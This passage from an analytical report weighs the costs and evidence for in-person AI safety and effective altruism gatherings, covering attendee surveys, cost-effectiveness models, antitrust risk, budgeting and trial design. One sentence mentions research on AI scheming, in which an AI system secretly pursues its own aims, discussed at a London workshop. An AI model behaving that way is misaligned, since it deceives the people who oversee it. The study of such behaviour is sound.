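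Low response rates make the surveys hard to interpret. At EA Global London in 2025, 523 people, a third of those attending, answered the feedback survey and gave an average of 9.07 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the event. Only 5% to 10% of attendees answer CEA's follow-up surveys three to four months after a conference. If 10% reply and half of them report a career change, the true share among all attendees could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. It is probably near the lower end, because people with good news have more reason to reply.

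Some of CEA's follow-up stories are impressive. A law professor and a state legislator who met at EA Global in the Bay Area in 2024 began working on an AI liability bill. Another attendee became chief operating officer of a small AI safety organisation after talking to people there. CEA presents these stories as illustrations, and they show that a conference can lead to important work, but not how often it does. FAR.AI's events page offers testimonials instead of outcome figures, and organisers seldom publish negative testimonials.

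### What attendees think would have happened

EA Global attendees rate the conference about six times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with their time. *10 years of EA Global* (2025) gives a similar range of five to six times for the conferences since 2018. If these figures are means, a few very high ratings could account for much of their size. For example, if nine people answer "twice as valuable" and one answers "40 times", the mean is 5.8.

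People also can't know whom they would have met elsewhere. After the hurricane cancelled their conference, political scientists seem to have replaced many of the partners they would have found there with people from outside it. If the meeting had gone ahead, they could have truthfully credited it with their new collaborations without realising that they would have found other partners anyway.

The same applies to jobs and donations. The small AI safety organisation would probably have hired someone else as chief operating officer, so the conference contributed the difference between the two candidates. Another attendee met a donor who gave about $35,000 to an animal charity, and estimated a 5% chance that they would have met without the conference. On that estimate, the charity gained about $33,000 on average. Animals gained much less if the donor would otherwise have given the money to a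 similar charity.

Still, asking about one decision is better than asking for a general rating. A person who became co-director of a national effective altruism group estimated a 50% chance that they would have applied without the conference. That is also a guess, but it concerns a decision the person had been thinking about.

### A comparison group in Australia

The organisers of a 2023 EAGx conference in Melbourne surveyed attendees and a group of non-attendees about their recent behaviour and current views, then surveyed them again six months later. The surveys covered 20 numerical measures, such as friends in the effective altruism movement, volunteering and job applications. Only donations changed differently in the two groups, falling sharply among non-attendees.

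That difference was probably due to the timing of the surveys. The first survey covered the end of Australia's tax year in June, when some people make their annual donation, and the second did not. The non-attendees included more large donors, so their giving appeared to fall sharply.

The lack of any other difference between attendees and non-attendees is weak evidence that the conference had no effect. Only 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees completed both surveys, so the study had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect. If the conference caused one attendee in 20 to change careers, that would be about two of the 38.

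A lottery among borderline applicants would be more convincing. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who change jobs would take about 430 people in each group, so CEA would have to combine data from several conferences. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, but they are the people a slightly larger conference would admit.

### The 2023 cost-effectiveness models

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published models that put a value on its own events. They measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year's work by a scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist deliberately misleading inputs. For each participant, the models added up 60 years of:

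research time × seniority × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI

The benefit was the total with the event minus the total without it. A professor counted as ten scientists, and a doctoral student or engineer counted as a tenth of a scientist.

| Use of money | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
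| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, with prizes | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, the social was 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist. The result depends on the assumption that the social made its guests' later research slightly more relevant to safety, raising its average relevance in the model from about 0.21 to 0.26. The increase is small, but it applies for years to about 300 people, many of them professors. That count includes anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

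Nobody had compared the guests' research before and after the social. The modellers took their figure for how much it changed from estimates by people who run such programmes. Halving that figure would halve the benefit, and if guests returned to exactly the same research, it would be zero. The modellers warned that two plausible views about relevance could produce results that differ more than a thousandfold, and called their work a starting point.

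The $5,200 cost also left out the guests' time. If 300 people spent two hours at the social and their time was worth $100 an hour, the total was about $65,000. The social would then yield about 2,300 research years per million dollars, a twelfth of the published figure.

Other assumptions affected the totals more than the ranking. In the models, research lost 20% of its value for each year of delay, on the assumption that early work shapes a young field. This discount, together with allowances for falling productivity and people leaving AI, cut the estimates for the events to about one-fourteenth.

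More recent arguments for this kind of spending rely on career histories. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* noticed that in its stories, the encouragement to work on a particular problem often came from workshops and in-person events. But stories about people who now work on AI safety leave out those who attended the same workshops and didn't change what they worked on.

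### Who is missing, and who agrees with whom

Published results also don't cover people who could not come. In 2023, CEA planned to raise its usual ticket price from $200 to perhaps $500, with discounts for students and people on low incomes. One commenter worried that this would make the movement more insular, since newcomers have the least reason to believe a ticket is worth the money. CEA has become better at directing travel support to people who need it. Attendees used about 98% of the support it approved for London in 2025, compared with 70–75% in the past.

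Funding does not help a researcher who is refused a visa. AIES sells virtual tickets but requires at least one author of each accepted paper to present in person, which could exclude a sole author without a visa. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker lists NeurIPS 2026 in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. Having three venues gives researchers a better chance of reaching one of them, but those at different venues will not meet in person.

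Groupthink is a risk when the same few hundred people keep meeting. Suppose 200 people at a workshop hold views with an average correlation of 0.1, because they read the same papers and talk to each other. The reliability of their average opinion is then equal to that of a much smaller independent group:

200 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 10 people

Organisers can unintentionally make this worse. After a survey at one invitation-only event on existential risk, a critic pointed out that widely read memos on the reading list had promoted one of the risks in the survey. An organiser agreed that the agenda and popular memos had emphasised it, but doubted that they had swayed attendees much. Surveying attendees before sending the reading list would have helped show whether they had.

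Inviting critics helps too. At the London workshop, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute argued that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, may be misleading because its methods are circular. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research studies scheming, also spoke there.

### When rivals discuss slowing down

Staff of competing AI companies also take a legal risk if they discuss jointly slowing AI development. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and an informal understanding can count as an agreement. Good intentions are a poor defence; in 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

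On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). These are only allegations, and they concern public statements, not a conference. But a private workshop gives rivals an opportunity to reach an agreement, and plaintiffs could cite that opportunity alongside other evidence.

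The companies' leaders disagree about how much antitrust law limits their cooperation on safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

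Until there is such guidance, organisers can reduce the risk by controlling the agenda. Comparing ways to test a model for dangerous abilities is much safer than discussing when each company will release its next one. A lawyer can review the programme and attend any session on pauses or release dates. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop* page says that conversations there were off the record by default, but such a rule offers little protection because a court could still order participants to testify.

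American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, even if the legislation would restrict competition. Companies that want everyone to slow down are therefore safer asking officials to require a slowdown than agreeing to one among themselves.

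## How to divide a budget for AI safety and governance gatherings

An organiser choosing between a workshop, a video meeting and a travel fund can compare them by working out what each extra result costs:

cost per extra result = (cost in person − cost of the alternative) / (results in person − results of the alternative)

The cost of a gathering includes venues, staff, fares and hotels, whoever pays for them. It also includes the value of what attendees would otherwise have done with their time. The alternative to a gathering is the best other way to reach the same goal, which might be an online meeting, a session at a conference people already attend, or no event.

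The organiser has to decide what counts as a result. In the comments on *How much do EAGs cost and why*, an EA Global organiser suggested "impact-adjusted plan changes per $", which gives more weight to career changes that do more good. Whatever the measure, a result that only replaces another counts only for any gain in quality.

Dividing the whole cost of an event by all of its results, as people often do, can be very misleading. Suppose a Scialog meeting for 50 people costs $2,000 per person in person and $300 online. At the rates RCSA reported, 44 people would submit a proposal after meeting in person and 40 after meeting online. The in-person meeting costs about $2,300 for each person who submits. But it costs $85,000 more than the online meeting and leads only four more people to submit, which is about $21,000 for each extra person.

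A funder should also ask whether the event would have happened without its money. *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* tries to account for this. It uses a survey of about 500 attendees to score the value of what each gained, and reduces the score if the attendee thought they would probably have gained it anyway. It then makes a similar adjustment, which event budgets usually leave out, for events that organisers said they could have held without CEA's support. The scores are subjective, and people with unusually good or bad experiences may not have replied.

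### A large conference and a local evening

The first example assumes that the political science meeting that the hurricane cancelled would have cost $2,000 per person. CEA spent between $1,500 and $2,500 per person on EA Global conferences in 2022 and 2023, according to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities*. Campos and colleagues estimated that the cancellation lost one pair of co-authors for every 55 people on the programme, so each extra pair would have cost 55 × $2,000 = $110,000.

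The second example is a local evening like Harvard's. If the room and food cost $100 a head, an evening for 35 people would cost $3,500. A room of 35 people contains 35 × 34 / 2 = 595 pairs, and sharing a room raised the rate of joint applications by 0.12 percentage points. The evening would add 595 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.7 applications, at about $4,900 each.

The table adds the cost of attendees' time, assuming $50 an hour for 32 hours at the conference and 2.25 hours at the evening event. It also shows that each extra result costs twice as much if half the gain is displacement.

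| Costs included | Conference, per extra pair of co-authors | Evening, per extra joint application |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | $110,000 | $4,900 |
| Money only, half the gain displaced | $220,000 | $9,800 |
| Money and time | $198,000 | $10,400 |
| Money and time, half the gain displaced | $396,000 | $20,800 |

These are central estimates from imprecise studies. At the favourable end of the margins of error, the money-only figures fall to about $65,000 and $2,300. At the other end, the events add nothing, so they would not be worth funding at any price. The conference figure also assumes that everyone on the programme would have travelled. If only the 69% who were almost certain to attend had gone, the figure would be about $76,000.

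The evening looks more than 20 times cheaper, but a joint application is worth much less than a joint paper. About 175 of the Harvard applications competed for some 15 main grants, or roughly 12 for each. If one extra application in 12 led to a project that would not otherwise have happened, each such project would cost about $59,000. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the number of grants was fixed and an extra application could win only by beating another project. Boudreau and colleagues took no position on whether events like theirs raise productivity overall, because attendees could have used the time for something else.

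Both events added about one result for every 50 people, although each participant at the conference had about 120 times as many possible partners. Bigger gatherings therefore do not seem to add more results per person, probably because people have time to talk to only a few others.

New collaborations alone would rarely justify a large conference at these prices. For $110,000, a funder could support a doctoral student for about two years, using the $50,000 a year that the Center for AI Safety assumed in its models. Other benefits would have to justify the rest of the conference's cost, such as improving papers, helping people find jobs or bringing newcomers into a field.

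### What a policy event has to achieve

Policy events aim at something rarer and more valuable than a joint paper, so it makes sense to work backwards from the cost:

break-even change in the chance of adoption = extra cost of the event / value of adoption

Suppose a two-day meeting of officials and researchers costs $200,000, including their time, and a good policy would be worth $100 million to the public. The meeting breaks even if it raises the chance of adoption by 0.2 percentage points. If an online meeting would have cost $40,000, the in-person one has to raise that chance by at least 0.16 points more than the online one to justify the extra $160,000.

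Attending the session for Brazilian mayors raised adoption by about ten percentage points, 50 times the increase this meeting would need to be worthwhile. A meeting about rules for AI companies would probably have a much smaller effect, though it might still be worth holding.

Nobody could confirm such a small effect from one event. Suppose a meeting that works raises a policy's chance of adoption from 10% to 10.2%. Adoption is then only 1.02 times as likely after a meeting that works as after one that does nothing. If the government adopts the policy, someone who began with a 50% belief that the meeting worked should move to 50.5%. Detecting the difference statistically would take more than 350,000 comparable policy decisions with a meeting and as many without one.

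A calculation like this can justify almost anything if the assumed value of the policy is high enough. One safeguard is to use the same value for every option. The $200,000 might instead pay a specialist to help officials for a year. If that would raise the chance of adoption by 0.5 points, the meeting is the worse choice even though it breaks even. Organisers should also subtract the chance of harm. If a meeting raises the chance of a good policy by 0.3 points and of an equally bad one by 0.2 points, the net gain is only 0.1 points, which is below the threshold.

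Organisers can learn little from final outcomes, so they should check earlier steps, such as whether an official asked for help with a draft and whether the wording then changed. These checks can show that an event failed at an early step, but they can't prove that it was worth its cost.

### Spreading results

For finished work, the evidence favours putting the paper online and presenting it at events that people already attend. An early version of de Leon and McQuillin's study found that papers presented at a conference received 15 to 17 extra downloads and were five percentage points more likely to be cited within two years. If each presenter cost $2,000 and these were the only benefits, each extra download would cost about $125 and each extra cited paper $40,000, whereas an author could email the paper to 16 suitable readers for free.

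There is good evidence that an in-person talk gains more attention than a paper alone, but no study has compared in-person talks with live online ones. A researcher already going to NeurIPS should therefore give a talk at a safety workshop there, but a separate flight to give the same talk is hard to justify.

Online talks should have a fixed time. *MEEhubs2024* reports that remote participants at the microbial ecology conference that linked local hubs engaged little with posters and recordings, and some struggled to find time for them. Authors with unfinished work, especially newcomers, have a better reason to travel, because comments may improve the paper.

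### Forming research teams

A workshop of about 50 people, with assigned groups of three or four, is the best choice for forming teams. The evidence for assigning groups is fairly strong. The evidence for meeting in person is weaker, because *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* found that assigned conversations also worked online. If participants live a short train ride apart, they should meet in person. If most would need long flights, an online workshop will probably form nearly as many teams for much less money.

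Zajdela and Landry suggest that organisers consider how well a whole group fits together, not only how well each pair does. Nobody yet knows at what point more time together stops helping.

Organisers can use submitted abstracts to group people with some shared interests. Each group should at least have a problem in common. The evidence from Lane and colleagues that moderate overlap in interests works best is weak, but sorting abstracts costs little.

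Seed money gives a new team a reason to start and a deadline. At the four meeting series Zajdela and Landry studied, 17% to 33% of proposals won funding. No study has compared similar meetings with and without grants, so the effect of the money is unknown. Still, ten grants of $5,000 would cost half as much as bringing 50 people together at $2,000 each, and would pay for research even if they created no extra teams.

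An online workshop needs its own design. Andrew Feig of RCSA warned against running "the same event with the same structures" in both formats. But occasional remote participation can work. Two scientists who had to isolate during in-person Scialog meetings joined by video, found collaborators and wrote successful proposals. These are only two cases, and the organisers had few remote participants to look after.

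### Building trust in a new field

People entering a new field should meet in person early and then keep in touch by video. The evidence for this, mainly from Scialog's online meetings during the pandemic, is moderate at best. Newcomers should have priority for places because they have the fewest relationships to rely on.

The event doesn't have to be expensive. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reported ten new connections per attendee, the same as the year before, even though the cost per attendee had fallen by a third. Each reported connection cost about €39, down from €59. Attendees counted their own connections, and some of them would have met anyway, but there is no sign that the cheaper event was worse at introducing people.

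Cutting €50 per person from the cost of a 517-person conference would fund about 25 travel grants of €1,000. The grants should go to promising people who have few colleagues nearby and could not otherwise attend.

### Informing officials

Researchers should add a session to a convention that officials already attend, or offer individual help to offices that want it. Randomised trials support both approaches, so the evidence that contact can work is fairly good, but none tested whether the contact has to be in person.

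Adding a session to an existing event is much cheaper than holding a separate one. In Brazil, one extra town adopted the reminder letters for every ten mayors who attended. If a session at an existing convention costs $100 per mayor, each adoption costs $1,000. If the organisers instead fly the same mayors to a separate event at $2,000 each, each adoption costs $20,000.

An AI safety group could email officials short summaries to find out who is interested, then offer those officials a meeting before they draft a bill.

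### Talks between rivals

The best format for rivals is probably a small in-person meeting that brings the same people back each year, with video calls in between. The evidence is weak and comes from case histories and interviews. It supports repeated contact over a single large conference, because the Soviet scientist changed his mind about missile defence over several meetings.

A funder should be prepared to pay for years without a visible result. A dialogue for 20 people that meets twice a year, at $5,000 per person per meeting, costs $200,000 a year, or $1.6 million over the eight years between the scientists' first discussions and the ABM Treaty. If an agreement would be worth $1 billion, the dialogue breaks even if it makes the agreement 0.16 percentage points more likely. That seems achievable if participants can reach decision-makers, but not if they only sign statements with people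 who already agree with them.

### Which to fund first

Improving events that will happen anyway is cheapest and should come first. Assigning small groups and inviting people who do not know each other costs little more than staff time. Small workshops should come next, with money set aside for teams that form there. A new large conference should come last, unless the field has no regular meeting.

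Returns also diminish as the same people keep meeting. A workshop of 50 strangers has 1,225 pairs who could meet. If each person gets to know 20 others at the first workshop, 725 pairs still don't know each other, so there are about 40% fewer introductions left for a second. The second workshop may still help teams that have already formed, but the organiser could pay for only those teams to travel.

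A funder that has $500,000 a year and mainly wants more research might spend $200,000 on two workshops and $150,000 on seed grants. Another $100,000 could pay for travel by outsiders and return visits by new teams, leaving $50,000 to measure the results. No study has tested a split like this, so the funder should change it as evidence comes in.

### A trial across several events

*Have you thought about including randomisation to facilitate evaluation?* suggests that event organisers use a lottery to choose among applicants near the admissions cutoff. They would still admit the strongest applicants and turn down unsuitable ones. They might lose some good attendees, but not many if they cannot reliably rank borderline applicants anyway. There may be enough applicants for a lottery, since EAGxAmsterdam received 906 applications and had 517 attendees.

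Research funders already use similar lotteries. The British Academy began trialling one for its small grants in 2022. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy* that the number of applicants then rose significantly, with a larger rise among Asian and British Asian applicants. Other changes may have contributed to the rise, but the lottery evidently did not deter people from applying.

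The draw could give each borderline applicant a place in person, a place at a live online version, or only the recordings and a directory of attendees. Organisers should compare the groups as drawn, including people who don't turn up, because those who do are probably keener. At the event, they could also assign people to rooms or tables at random.

Before the first event, the organisers should publish a short list of outcomes to measure, such as new joint papers within two years and job changes. The list should be short because if they tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, they could expect one to look like a success by chance. It should include each person's total output, to check whether new joint papers are replacing other work.

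Collaborations between any two people are so rare that the trial would have to be large. The number of pairs needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of collaboration in the two groups, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 0.16% to 0.28%, as at Harvard, would require 7.85 × 0.00439 / 0.00000144, or about 24,000 pairs in each group. The Harvard experiment had only 6,702 pairs in the same room, which gave it about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found.

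Ten events, each with four rooms of 35 people, would provide almost 24,000 pairs who shared a room and many more who did not. But pairs that share a person are not independent, because one sociable researcher can account for several collaborations. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for this, which barely changed their margin of error. The adjustment could matter more in a field where a few people join many teams. If it raised the variance by half, the trial would need 36,000 pairs in each group, which would take about 15 events.

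Comparing online with in-person events is harder still. If the online version produced half the gain of the in-person one, detecting the difference would take about 109,000 pairs in each group. For this comparison, the trial would need to measure a more common outcome, such as whether two people exchanged a draft or held a follow-up call within six months.

Small groups should be much easier to study. At Scialog, 15% of pairs who shared a small session applied together, compared with 1.7% of other pairs. If random groups produced a difference that large, about 64 pairs of each kind would be enough to detect it, and a single workshop could provide that many. This study would test whether organisers can influence who works with whom, whereas the lottery would test whether the event increases the total number of collaborations.

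For everything else, organisers such as CEA and FAR.AI would have to pool their data. They would need to define outcomes the same way and ask for consent at registration, since privacy concerns prevented a similar comparison at the Gordon conferences. They should also commit in advance to publishing the results, because an organiser whose funding depends on events has a reason to withhold disappointing ones.
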